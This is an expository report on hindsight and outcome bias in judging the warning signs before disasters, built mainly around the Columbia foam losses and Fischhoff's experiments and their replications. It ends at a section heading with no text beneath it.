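# Hindsight bias and the warning signs found after engineering disasters

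## The dispute over warning signs before disasters

After an engineering disaster, investigators search the files and list the odd measurements, small failures and unanswered memos that preceded it. Such a list usually makes the disaster look predictable to readers who know the outcome. Since the 1970s, psychologists, sociologists and accident researchers have argued over how clear these warning signs were at the time, and how much they seem clear only in hindsight.

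The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a useful case because it is so well documented. Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003. According to the accident board's executive summary, carried by Spaceflight Now, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds into the flight and breached the heat protection on the front edge of the left wing. The foam came from the left bipod ramp, a block of insulation shaped by hand over one of the fittings that hold the orbiter to the tank. The orbiter broke up on its way home two weeks after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

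In 2004 Government Executive, a magazine for US federal managers, published *Warning Signals*, a timeline of the Columbia case with seven dated entries. It lists six earlier times foam came off the same ramp, in 1983, 1990, 1992 (twice), 1994 and October 2002, and ends with Columbia. The list makes the decision to keep flying look close to insane.

The timeline omits the flights in between, but its source, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), covers them. The magazine also took a wrong date from the report: the 1994 launch was in March, not October. Debris had damaged the orbiter on every shuttle flight. Photographs show foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions with pictures, and orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. The Board found ramp losses on only 7 of the 72 flights with good enough images, or about one in ten, and the six before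 Columbia's last flight all landed safely. The only shuttle NASA had lost until then, Challenger in 1986, broke up because a seal failed in a booster rocket.

On the day before the launch, a careful observer could have concluded little about the danger from ramp losses. NASA knew of four at the time, because nobody had noticed the other two. If each loss had an even chance of destroying the orbiter, four safe landings in a row would still happen one time in sixteen. If the chance were one in ten, they would happen about two times in three. The landings therefore could neither rule out a serious danger nor demonstrate one. An observer who grouped the ramp losses with all other foam losses would have been much less worried, and NASA's managers did group them that way. A briefing slide of October 31, 2002 listed as a reason to fly that foam had caused no "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights.

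NASA also had a record of serious damage from December 1988, when the shuttle Atlantis landed with 707 dents and one tile missing. Its commander later told the Board that the hull might have burned through if a thick aluminum plate had not happened to be under the gap. But that debris had most likely come from the nose of a booster, not from the tank, and NASA switched to a better material for the nose and closed the matter. The Board criticized managers for relying on past successful flights, which could not establish how dangerous a large piece of foam was, without the engineering analysis that might have shown it.

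### Four terms

In this report, a *warning sign* is an event, measurement or practice that was on record before an accident and that people say indicated the accident was coming. The October 2002 foam loss counts because people say this about it, whether or not anyone could have inferred much from it at the time.

*Hindsight bias* is judging an outcome to have been more foreseeable than it was because one knows that it happened. *Outcome bias* is judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the people making it knew. NASA launched Endeavour in November 2002 on a rationale that also cleared the way for Columbia's launch in January. Endeavour returned safely, but Columbia broke up and seven people died. Believing it was plain in January that Columbia was doomed is hindsight bias. A critic who condemns the January launch but not the November one, purely because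 of what happened next, shows outcome bias, and can do so even while accepting that nobody could have foreseen the breakup.

A *signal* is an observation that bears on the coming outcome, and *noise* is the many similar observations that do not. The terms come from communications engineering and entered this dispute through a book about a military surprise.

### Pearl Harbor and the idea of incubation

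In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked why the United States was so unprepared on December 7, 1941, when its intelligence services could read secret Japanese codes. Some people blamed negligent commanders, and others suspected a plot by the President. According to her Los Angeles Times obituary, *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*, she worked largely from 39 volumes of congressional hearings. She found that the country had never had so complete an intelligence picture of an enemy. But the pieces were scattered among rival services, and the CIA's *Review Pearl Harbor* stresses her qualification that no one person or agency ever held all the signals at once. She wrote that a signal is perfectly clear after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" beforehand, in a passage reproduced on a UNC course page.

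This is one case, and Wohlstetter studied it because it ended in disaster. She could show that the noise was there, but not measure how far knowing about the attack distorts a later reader's judgment. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff set out to measure that in his doctoral research. In *Hindsight bias*, a short introduction to his papers on the subject, he calls her book a strong influence and credits it with analyzing how the bias led people to blame the Navy commander, Kimmel, for missing signals that lay "buried in noise."

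Barry Turner, a British sociologist, approached the question through industrial accidents. His *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) draws on public inquiry reports and describes a sequence of stages, which the retrospective *Barry Turner* sets out. An organization starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and matching precautions. Events that conflict with those beliefs then accumulate unnoticed during an incubation period, often years long. A precipitating event exposes them, and the disaster follows at once. Rescue comes next, followed by a slower readjustment of beliefs that includes the inquiry's recommendations.

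Turner gave mostly ordinary reasons why people miss the signs during incubation. Rigid beliefs keep them from noticing some events, and a conspicuous problem can draw attention from a worse one. Staff dismiss complaints from outsiders, information gets lost in complicated projects, safety rules go out of date, and people are reluctant to fear the worst. He warned readers against judging decision-makers too harshly "in the light of the knowledge that hindsight gives us."

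The warning does not solve one problem with the incubation idea: nobody can identify an incubation period until a disaster has ended it. Discrepant events presumably accumulate in many organizations that never have a disaster, but Turner could not tell how many because he worked from inquiry reports.

### What each side claims

Fischhoff claims that people who know an outcome overestimate how foreseeable it was, and mostly fail to notice that the knowledge has changed their view. He distinguishes this bias from what people can genuinely learn from an outcome. Engineers, for example, did learn something about foam from the Columbia disaster.

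Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who wrote a long study of the Challenger launch and then worked on the Columbia Board's staff, argues that NASA got used to anomalies. She calls this the *normalization of deviance*, the gradual process by which an organization comes to accept departures from expected performance. Anomalies turned up on every mission, and she writes in *System Effects* that the ones that mattered reached engineers as mixed, weak or routine signals.

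Safety scientist Sidney Dekker's principle of *local rationality* holds that people's actions made sense to them given their knowledge, goals and attention at the time. On this view, an investigator who lists what the operators missed is describing how the situation looks after the accident, which does not explain why the operators acted as they did.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) take a blunter, opposing view in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They write that the hazards behind Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima, Bhopal and Challenger were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon." They attribute this to social, political and economic causes, such as bad incentives and constant hurry. If they are right, talk of weak signals risks excusing people who failed to act on known hazards.

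The two camps are closer on the facts than they sound. On Challenger, Kroll and colleagues rely on Vaughan's own research and say only that "some" people across NASA's many teams and contractors knew of the risk. Vaughan goes further, saying that everyone at the agency knew about the eroding seals and the falling foam. She calls the history "littered with early warning signs" and thinks both accidents might have been prevented. But she denies that the people involved had defined these problems as threats to the flight. The dispute therefore depends a good deal on what "known" means, since an engineer can know for twenty years that foam falls off without knowing that it can open a hole in a wing.

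### Three things that "missed" can mean

Much of the dispute arises because people use the same verb for three different situations. The classification below is this report's own, except for one distinction that Turner made.

Two of the warning signs, the foam losses from the ramp in October 1992 and March 1994, went unnoticed until the Board had NASA review its pictures after the Columbia accident. There may have been other losses that nobody has found. On 41 of the 113 flights, the images were too poor to show whether the ramp had shed foam. If it did so at the same rate as on the other flights, about four of the 41 would have had a loss.

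People saw other signs but found them ambiguous. Most of the foam record is of this kind. CBS News reported that before Endeavour's launch, the tank specialists made ramp foam their only "special topic" of concern, then judged the risk "no higher/no lower" than on earlier flights. They had considered the foam and read it as harmless.

In some cases, people understood a warning sign but someone with more authority overruled them. The closest example in the foam record is from October 2002, when a group of NASA photo analysts recommended classifying the latest loss of foam from the ramp as an "In-Flight Anomaly." That classification would have required NASA to fix the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. The program's control board refused and asked for a study instead, and the study's due date was eventually moved to after Columbia's flight. The example is imperfect because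 the analysts asked for a classification, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board does not report them saying that foam could destroy an orbiter. A clear case would need a document from before the accident in which one person states the danger and another decides to go ahead anyway.

Hindsight bias mainly affects judgments about ambiguous signs. To decide whether one of them was "missed," a reader has to estimate how clear it looked to someone who did not know the outcome, and knowing the outcome distorts that estimate. The Board's wording shows how hard this is to avoid, since it calls the October 2002 loss a "strong signal" in a sentence that begins "in retrospect." If nobody saw the sign, there is no interpretation of it to second-guess, though hindsight can still make it seem obvious where people should have looked. If somebody understood the danger and said so, readers can judge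 the warning from the document itself. The risk in that case is outcome bias, which means judging the decision to overrule the warning by its result, because managers also overrule plenty of warnings that come to nothing, and nobody holds an inquiry into those.

Turner limited incubation to events that people misperceive or fail to notice, and excluded cases whose only cause was a poor response to a recognized warning. His theory and the complaint of Kroll and colleagues are therefore partly about different accidents.

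Ambiguous evidence does not excuse all of NASA's mistakes. The October 2002 slide included the false claim that nobody had changed the design of the ramp. NASA's safety office put the chance of no further foam loss there at 99 percent, using a calculation that left out three known losses and counted the right-hand ramp, which had never shed any foam. Anyone could have caught these errors at the time, so the Board's criticism of them does not depend on hindsight.

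Hindsight can also distort how warning signs are sorted. After an accident, people are tempted to classify an ambiguous sign as one that was understood, because anyone who worried about it now seems to have known what would happen. Only what people wrote down at the time can show whether they understood the sign or were just worried by it.

### From describing accidents to predicting them

Even if every warning sign on the investigators' list is accurate and relevant, the list alone cannot show whether finding the same signs in a risky operation today means that an accident is on its way. In a 1994 passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, Charles Perrow, the sociologist of "normal accidents," explained that accident investigations are "left censored," meaning that they examine the systems that failed but not the ones with the same characteristics that have not failed. The risk analyst Elisabeth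 Paté-Cornell drew attention to another gap in an address summarized by the National Academies. Sometimes people recognize a precursor and act, and perhaps avert a disaster. A list compiled from accidents leaves out those precursors.

The foam timeline is a fair description, apart from the one date, but it works badly as a forecasting rule. Anyone who had predicted a disaster on the flight after each ramp loss would have been wrong all six times. That person would still have been right to demand a better ramp, so a sign can be a poor guide to when an accident will happen and still point to a fault worth repairing.

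Kroll and colleagues want the lessons of past disasters applied to AI. They write that the preconditions for disaster exist "widely within the information technology sector," including cultures of "no bad news," relentless rush work and weak internal controls. They may well be right, but the more widespread these conditions are, the less they help an inspector decide which company to visit first.

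## Laboratory experiments on knowing the outcome

Fischhoff's doctoral research included three experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's judgment and whether they can set that knowledge aside. He reported them in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a journal on safety in health care reprinted in 2003.

For the first experiment he recruited about 370 students at two Israeli universities. They read passages of around 150 words about events they were unlikely to have heard of. One passage described a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, another described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two came from a psychotherapist's case reports. Each passage had four possible outcomes. One group read the passage alone. Four other groups read it with an added final sentence that stated one of the four outcomes as fact. Everyone then estimated how probable each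 outcome had been in light of the passage, and rated how much each fact in it had mattered.

Each reader got a version at random, and three of the four endings were false. The false endings make the design convincing. If only the true ending had raised readers' estimates, they might have recognized the history or noticed something in the passage that did point to the result. Neither explanation could account for a false ending raising their estimates.

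### The Gurkha passage

The passage describes Gurkha raids on the northern frontier of Bengal. An exchange of land had failed to stop them, and Hastings, the British governor-general, decided to deal with the Gurkhas for good. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave and fought on ground that suited them, while the older British commanders knew only war on the plains. Troops and animals suffered from heat and cold, and the officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses." The passage stops soon after that, when a reader could still defend almost any prediction.

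Among English-speaking students, with 20 in each group, readers who saw no ending gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average. Readers who were told that the British had won, as they really had, gave it 57.2 percent. Readers given a false ending also rated that ending as more likely than readers given no ending did: 38.4 percent compared with 21.3 for a Gurkha victory, 48.0 compared with 32.3 for a stalemate without a peace settlement, and 27.0 compared with 12.3 for a stalemate with one.

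Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, because he gave two of the four passages to two different sets of students. In every comparison, students who were told that an outcome had happened rated it more probable than students who were not told. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. The British victory showed the largest difference, so that example overstates the typical effect.

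Fischhoff used the term *creeping determinism* for people's tendency to see a reported outcome as more or less inevitable, without consciously believing that everything is fated. Only 2.1 percent of his readers who were told an outcome gave it a probability of 100 percent, and nearly 30 percent of them rated it no higher than the average reader who wasn't told one.

Readers who were told the outcome gave it about twice the odds that readers who weren't told did. The increase in odds was largest for outcomes that the uninformed readers thought unlikely, which could mean that hindsight bias is especially strong for disasters. Part of this pattern could be a statistical artifact, though. With about 20 readers in a group, the uninformed readers' average estimate for some outcomes will be too low by chance, which exaggerates the apparent effect of knowing those outcomes.

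A higher estimate can be reasonable, because an outcome can be evidence about what came before it. Fischhoff and Beyth acknowledged this in an early report on this research.

### The same facts in a different order

The relevance ratings relate most directly to warning signs. Fischhoff divided the Gurkha passage into twelve facts and asked readers to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant or important each one was in determining the outcome. He published the average ratings from a second group of readers, 80 Hebrew-speaking students. Six of the facts appear below.

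| Fact in the passage | No ending | British victory | Gurkha victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers learned caution only after sharp reverses | 4.28 | 5.78 | 4.11 |
| In the mountains it was hard even to find the enemy | 4.39 | 5.72 | 3.72 |
| An exchange of land had failed to stop the raids | 4.22 | 5.28 | 3.55 |
| The campaign began in 1814 and "was not glorious" | 4.50 | 4.61 | 5.89 |
| There were only some 12,000 Gurkhas | 6.00 | 4.44 | 5.11 |
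| One general escaped the minor defeats | 5.56 | 4.11 | 4.78 |

Readers who were not told the outcome ranked the sharp reverses eleventh out of twelve, while readers who were told that the British had won ranked them first. The small number of Gurkhas ranked first in the former group and tied for tenth in the latter. Readers who believed that the Gurkhas had won ranked the inglorious campaign first and rated the sharp reverses 4.11, near the middle of the scale.

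In all six sets of readers, knowing the outcome made some facts seem more relevant and others less relevant, but it had little effect on how relevant the facts seemed on average. An investigator who sorts a file into signals and noise after an accident is doing much the same thing with far more documents.

Individual rows of the table are less reliable than the overall pattern. A typical group had fewer than 20 readers, and Fischhoff picked out the sharp reverses as an example after seeing the results. It is easy to explain why officers who learn caution go on to win, but it would have been just as easy to explain why an army that suffers sharp reverses goes on to lose. Readers with the Gurkha ending did not interpret the reverses that way. Some other results make little sense. Readers who thought the Gurkhas had won rated their bravery and favorable terrain at 4.11, well below the 5.50 from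 readers who had no ending.

One can also argue that these ratings contain no error. Someone explaining a British victory should choose different facts from someone explaining a British defeat, and readers who were not told the outcome had a vaguer question to answer. But readers would be wrong to believe that the facts had stood out in the same way before they knew the outcome. Fischhoff's other two experiments tested whether people make that error.

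### Trying to set the ending aside

In Experiment 2, Fischhoff gave 80 new students all four passages, each with an ending, and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They mostly failed to do this, and in 13 of 16 comparisons they rated the stated outcome as more likely than the earlier readers without an ending had, by 9.2 points on average. This was slightly less than the 10.8 points in Experiment 1, but the difference could be due to chance.

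The Gurkha passage showed little hindsight bias this time. Readers who were supposed to ignore a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8 percent, against 29.4 percent from readers who had not been told of it, and estimates for two of the other three outcomes were slightly below the baseline. Fischhoff saw no apparent reason for this except sampling error. The therapy cases showed a larger effect. The estimate for one outcome for a patient called Mrs. Dewar rose from 34.4 to 52.8 percent. But the baseline came from Experiment 1, and for some passages from students at a different university, so these comparisons lack the random assignment that made the first experiment strong.

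The relevance ratings do not depend on that baseline. All 80 students came from one class and differed only in which endings they got, so the groups should have rated the facts alike if they had ignored the endings, but their ratings differed. Students who had to ignore a British victory believed they would have seen the importance of the sharp reverses anyway, while those who had to ignore a Gurkha victory believed they would have dismissed the reverses.

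Fischhoff also reported that 128 of 184 ratings differed from those of readers given no ending in the same direction as in Experiment 1. This is weaker evidence than it looks because both sets of ratings are compared with the same baseline. Random error in that baseline alone could make about two thirds of the ratings, or roughly 123, agree.

Experiment 3 comes nearest to what an accident board does, because it asked people to judge what others had been able to see. Another 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Some of the guessers were told an ending, and in 14 of 16 cases they guessed a higher probability for it than those who were not told, by 8.7 points on average. The difference was larger for the Gurkha passage, where knowing the ending raised the guesses from 26.4 to 39.4 percent for a British victory and from 24.5 to 42.6 percent for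 a Gurkha victory. Guessers who knew the ending also assumed that students without it had found the same facts important that they did themselves.

These experiments asked people to imagine their own ignorance or somebody else's. In another study, Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth compared people's real forecasts with their later memories of them. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. They also forgot how often they had been surprised. More of the events they had originally called very unlikely came true than their probabilities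 implied, but almost none of the events they remembered calling very unlikely did.

In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish three beliefs that such studies can detect. People may misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen"), see the event as inevitable ("It had to happen"), or credit themselves with foresight ("I knew it would happen"). Someone who complains that NASA's managers should have seen the accident coming extends the third belief to other people, as the guessers in Experiment 3 did.

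Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people absorb an outcome into everything else they know as soon as they hear it, so they keep no separate memory of what they knew before. He also suggested that people work backward from the outcome and so overlook the points where events could have gone differently. He compared this to solving a maze from the exit, which avoids the wrong turns.

### Replications and average effects

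In *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) examined the complaint, often made to researchers, that their results were so predictable that the study was a waste of time. Participants read descriptions of experiments, and those who were told a result thought it more likely to recur than those who were not told. Both groups were judging future results, so nobody had to pretend not to know the outcome.

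Psychologists usually report the size of the bias as *d*, the gap between the average answers of people who know the outcome and people who do not, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39, with a margin of error from 0.36 to 0.42. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who does not about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias.

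An older review, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), covered 122 studies, found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the estimate, and called the effect small. For two groups of equal size, that correlation is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35, so the two reviews found nearly the same effect but described it differently. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also estimated how many people might make a different decision because of the bias. Their estimates ranged from nobody to somewhere between 7 and 27 percent, depending on the task and the outcome.

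These averages combine very different tasks. Both reviews found that "almanac" questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities, produce unusually large effects. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, and smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. A disaster is a real event with a bad outcome, so the average probably overstates the effect to expect after one. Only 12 of the 95 studies in their review were unpublished, and if experiments that found no effect tended to go unpublished, the average is too high for that reason as well.

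Direct attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have given mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) very closely replicated his Experiment 2 and the first experiment of Slovic and Fischhoff. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, reports that the bias appeared among 890 participants in the replication of Experiment 2, with an average *d* of 0.60. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports a *d* of 0.40 among 608 participants in the replication of Slovic and Fischhoff.

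Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated Experiment 2 with 431 people in Brazil, following a plan registered in advance. They found no reliable difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not, and concluded that the experiment replicates poorly. Combining all the comparisons gave a *d* of 0.12, with a margin of error from 0.07 to 0.37. Such a margin is normally centered on the estimate, and this one is not, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. As printed, the margin excludes zero, which would mean a very small bias rather than none.

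FORRT counts a second failure, a 2024 study by Pinto. Like the Brazilian study, it extended the experiment to symptoms of depression, and it reported its result in almost the same words. The two may well share a sample, so they should not be counted as two failures against one success. Chen's team had twice as many participants, and their result agrees with decades of other experiments. Still, results of 0.60 and 0.12 are far apart for the same procedure. The narrow margin in the 2004 review is for the average across studies, so the bias in any particular group of people may fall outside it.

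Researchers who specialize in the bias have also raised doubts. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study in which Hartmut Blank and colleagues asked 351 scientists presenting posters at conferences how expected their results had been. If hindsight bias had affected the answers, it should have had less effect on scientists who had registered their predictions beforehand, but registration made no difference. Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. That conclusion seems too strong for this design. All the presenters knew their results, so the study had no comparison group without that knowledge, and registration may protect poorly against the bias.

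In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff writes that later studies have found the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings, and he lists safety engineering among the practical fields where people have blamed it for problems. He also writes that warnings about the bias have "no discernible effect." *I knew it all along*, a thesis on the subject, describes a 1977 experiment in which he told participants about the bias and instructed them to avoid it, but they still showed it. Guilbault and colleagues likewise found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. A paragraph about hindsight at the front of an accident report is therefore unlikely to protect its readers. Fischhoff thinks that helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time might do more.

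### Confidence about the next decision

Fischhoff also worries that people who think they knew it all along will underestimate how much they still have to learn. In the extreme, they could end up with "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future." Other psychologists, including Roese and Vohs, make the stronger claim that hindsight bias leads to general overconfidence, as if it were established. If they are right, people who study old accidents would come away too sure that they could spot the warning signs of the next one.

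In his University of Oregon dissertation, *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, Silverstein (2025) found that hardly anyone had tested the claim directly. He gave participants five seconds to pick the larger of two expressions, such as 25 percent of 30 and 10 percent of 70. During practice, a foresight group answered without learning whether they were right, a feedback group answered and then saw the solution, and a hindsight group saw the solution already marked and said which expression they would have picked. Everyone then predicted their score on 45 new problems and took the test.

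His main sample was 842 people online. The hindsight group claimed they would have got 86 percent of the practice problems right, while the other two groups got about 75 percent, so the hindsight group did show the bias. For the coming test, the hindsight group predicted a score of 64 percent, the feedback group 66 and the foresight group 56. At first this seems to confirm the theory, because people who had practiced in hindsight were more confident than people who had practiced without answers.

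But Silverstein had also asked for predictions before practice, which averaged 64 percent. Among people who did 25 practice problems, confidence fell by seven points in the foresight group and rose by two in the hindsight group, a rise that could easily be chance. After eight practice problems, the groups had not reliably diverged. So the gap opened because five-second arithmetic without any answers discouraged people, while hindsight practice left their confidence about the same. The hindsight group was not overconfident either, since all the groups scored about 75 percent on the test. A week later, its advantage over the foresight group had shrunk to four points and was no longer reliable.

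Silverstein replicated the main findings in person with 199 undergraduates. He also fitted a decision-making model to their answers and response times. It suggested that people with hindsight practice took in evidence more slowly and decided less cautiously than people who had practiced with feedback. If that holds up, learning from known answers can make later decisions worse without making people more confident.

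Silverstein's evidence comes from a single dissertation on one kind of arithmetic, and the participants underrated themselves from the start. Hindsight could still increase overconfidence in work where people already overrate their judgment. The hindsight group closely resembles engineers who learn about risk by reading accident reports, because they also see the answer before making any prediction. Silverstein's evidence suggests that these engineers would do better to read the file up to the day before the accident and write down a forecast before reading what happened.

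### From a page of text to years of engineering

Fischhoff's students and the engineers who worked on the shuttle were in different situations, which affects how far the results apply to the engineers, though not always in the same direction. The students spent 20 to 30 minutes on a questionnaire about people they would never meet, while the engineers followed one system for years, knew it in detail, and had flights to prepare.

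One difference between these experiments and a disaster like the loss of Columbia is how unlikely the outcome was. In Experiment 1, readers who were not given an ending put the least likely outcome at 6.3 percent. Suppose an engineer would have put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at 1 percent. Adding Fischhoff's average increase of 10.8 points would raise that to almost 12 percent, while doubling the odds would raise it to only about 2 percent. The experiments don't show which calculation is right for events this rare. If doubling is right, creeping determinism of the kind measured in the laboratory is much too weak to explain why the loss of Columbia looks obvious to people today.

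Other differences suggest that laboratory experiments understate the problem. Fischhoff's readers got the outcome in one sentence, whereas readers of an accident report get the full causal chain that the inquiry was set up to establish, from a piece of foam to a hole in the wing to the breakup. Roese and Vohs cite studies in which a straightforward causal explanation strengthens the bias, and they note that even a surprising outcome can strengthen it once people find a story that makes sense of the outcome.

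All the readers saw the same twelve facts in their passages, so the ending could change only how they ranked them. An investigator must also choose the facts from thousands of pages, and leaves most of them out. Someone who reads only the resulting list of warning signs can't notice that the omitted material once looked just as important. None of Fischhoff's three experiments measured this kind of selection.

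The students learned one outcome per passage, while engineers learn a new one after every flight. Before Columbia, almost all of those outcomes were good. If knowing that the British won makes sharp setbacks look like useful lessons, then knowing that the last shuttle landed safely could make its foam loss look like routine wear. On this reading, hindsight bias was already making the foam look harmless to NASA engineers before the accident. This goes well beyond what Fischhoff tested, and the evidence for or against it has to come from what the engineers wrote between flights.

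## Whether the accident is itself evidence about the earlier signs

Psychologists usually treat it as a mistake when people find the earlier evidence for an outcome stronger once they know it happened. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that this change is often perfectly rational. He still held that view in *Using reason, again and again* (Dizikes, 2026), an MIT News profile that quotes him calling such revisions "perfectly rational and what we should expect."

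Hedden considers someone who must judge how strongly another person's evidence supported a prediction, such as a juror deciding after a derailment whether a railroad was negligent. He accepts that good evidence sometimes misleads and a derailment cannot change how strong the earlier evidence was. But the juror can only estimate that strength, and Hedden thinks the derailment should affect the estimate.

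One reason is that the juror has not seen all the evidence. A longtime railroad employee has noticed many things that no briefing can convey. Evidence points toward the truth more often than away from it, so a derailment makes it more likely that the employee's observations pointed to danger. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, describes a similar real case. A police officer shot a driver who, he said, had reached into his coat as if for a weapon, but the driver was unarmed. Most of the appeals judges thought the lack of a weapon was irrelevant, because the officer could not have known about it. The dissenters replied that it could help a jury work out what kind of movement the driver had made. They have a point, since an unarmed man is less likely to move as if he were drawing a gun.

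Hedden's other reason applies even to a juror who has seen all the evidence, because people can misjudge the evidence they have. He imagines someone analyzing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who has forgotten how to do one step of the statistics. One method gives an exposed person a 99.9 percent chance of getting the cancer, and the other gives 0.1 percent. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the method that gave the higher figure is probably right, so the analyst now has a better idea of how to read the same data.

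Hedden also gives a general argument. If an expert tells you that your evidence strongly supports a prediction, you should become more confident in the prediction. In probability, if one claim makes another more likely, the second also makes the first more likely. So when the prediction comes true, you should become more confident that your evidence strongly supported it. Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, go further, arguing that almost all evidence is partly evidence about what you should make of your evidence.

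Hedden's argument requires only that accident investigators might have misjudged what the earlier evidence supported, which is possible because they are not perfect reasoners. A critic could object that a perfect reasoner would already know what the evidence supported and so would learn nothing about it from the outcome. Hedden doubts that even a perfect reasoner should be so certain. A perfect reasoner who learned that somebody had slipped her a drug that makes most people commit logical errors without noticing should allow that she might have made one.

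### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a reviewer reads the file on a machine and thinks two readings of the evidence are equally likely to be right. On the mild reading, the evidence supported a 5 percent chance of failure, and on the alarming reading, a 30 percent chance. Her best estimate is the average, 17.5 percent.

She then learns that the machine failed. Failure was six times as likely under the alarming reading as under the mild one, so her credence in the alarming reading rises from 50 percent to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86 percent. Her estimate of the chance of failure before it happened rises to 0.86 × 30 plus 0.14 × 5, or about 26 percent. Her reasoning is sound, but in an experiment her answer would look like hindsight bias.

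How much she should raise her estimate depends on how unsure she was. If *m* is her original estimate and *s* is the standard deviation of the chances she thought possible, her estimate after a failure should be *m* + *s*²/*m*. Here *s* is 12.5 percentage points, which gives an increase of about 9 points. If she had known the exact odds, as with a fair roulette wheel, *s* would be zero and the failure should not change her estimate.

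Hedden writes that people can still go "overboard" by shifting their estimates more than the outcome warrants, or can shift them for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. A reviewer who started from the same two readings and ended at 60 percent would be mistaken, because even the alarming reading supported only 30 percent.

### Gerken's reply and the false endings

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken replied to Hedden in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024). He restates Hedden's main insights as two principles and argues that psychologists often recognize these principles, use them in explanations and design studies around them. He concludes that ample evidence still supports both hindsight bias and outcome bias.

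Gerken is right that psychologists knew about the problem. In his 1975 paper, Fischhoff imagined a judge who had seen four campaigns like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas had won. After hearing of another Gurkha victory, this judge could reasonably raise an estimate of the Gurkhas' chances from 50 percent. Fischhoff doubted that such learning explained his first experiment, but at that stage he relied mostly on the skepticism of historians.

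The random false endings in that experiment do not refute Hedden, because readers may have been responding sensibly to false information. An ending that never happened cannot be a real clue to what the passage supported, but the readers didn't know it was false. A reader who believed in a Gurkha victory had as much reason to revise her view of the passage as one who believed in the British victory.

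The size of the effect is not decisive either. With four possible outcomes, the average starting estimate was 25 percent. By the formula above, a rational reader would make Fischhoff's average adjustment of 10.8 points if her uncertainty had a standard deviation of about 16 points, for example if she considered 9 and 41 percent equally plausible estimates. That much doubt seems reasonable after reading 150 words about an obscure war. The largest increase, for the British victory, would need a standard deviation of 28 points, which is harder to defend.

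False endings are still a serious problem for accident boards. The same page seemed to have pointed to whichever of the four endings it was given. A board member who feels that the file pointed to the accident would probably feel the same about a different accident, so she can't use the feeling as independent proof that this one was foreseeable. Even if Hedden is right, the accident has already contributed to that feeling, so counting the feeling as well as the accident would count the accident twice.

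Other designs give Gerken better support. In Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), students judged medical decisions and monetary gambles, and understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker. Hedden's point about unseen evidence therefore does not apply, and when a gamble has stated odds, there is hardly any evidence left to misread. The students still rated the thinking higher when the result was good. The original Experiment 1 had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a preregistered replication with 692.

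Studies that compare remembered forecasts with a record also reveal mistakes that Hedden's argument does not justify. Someone who has forgotten her forecast can reasonably use the outcome to help guess it. Her guesses will sometimes be wrong, but if she has a realistic view of her own forecasting, the errors should roughly cancel out over many events. In Fischhoff and Beyth's study of Nixon's trips, the errors leaned toward the outcome instead. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found the same pattern: recalled expectations shifted toward the outcome by 7.2 points on average.

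Some of the gap between hindsight and foresight estimates in other experiments may come from how the question was worded. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome were first asked to judge its probability in hindsight, and their average answer was about 59 percent. When they were then asked to judge it as if in foresight, the average fell to about 49 percent, a drop as large as the usual hindsight effect. Fischhoff got a much weaker result when he told readers to ignore the ending. Being asked both questions may have led people to think their answers should differ, so it is unclear how well they could do this unprompted.

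A conference poster by Kreis, Pachur and Groß (2021), *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge*, links the bias to learning more directly. The 292 participants estimated the populations of countries. Those who received relevant feedback showed hindsight bias, while those who saw the same numbers but believed they were movie budgets did not. So the bias appeared only when people thought the numbers were informative about populations. People can learn something true in this way and still be wrong about how much they knew before.

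### What the evidence supported and what people believed

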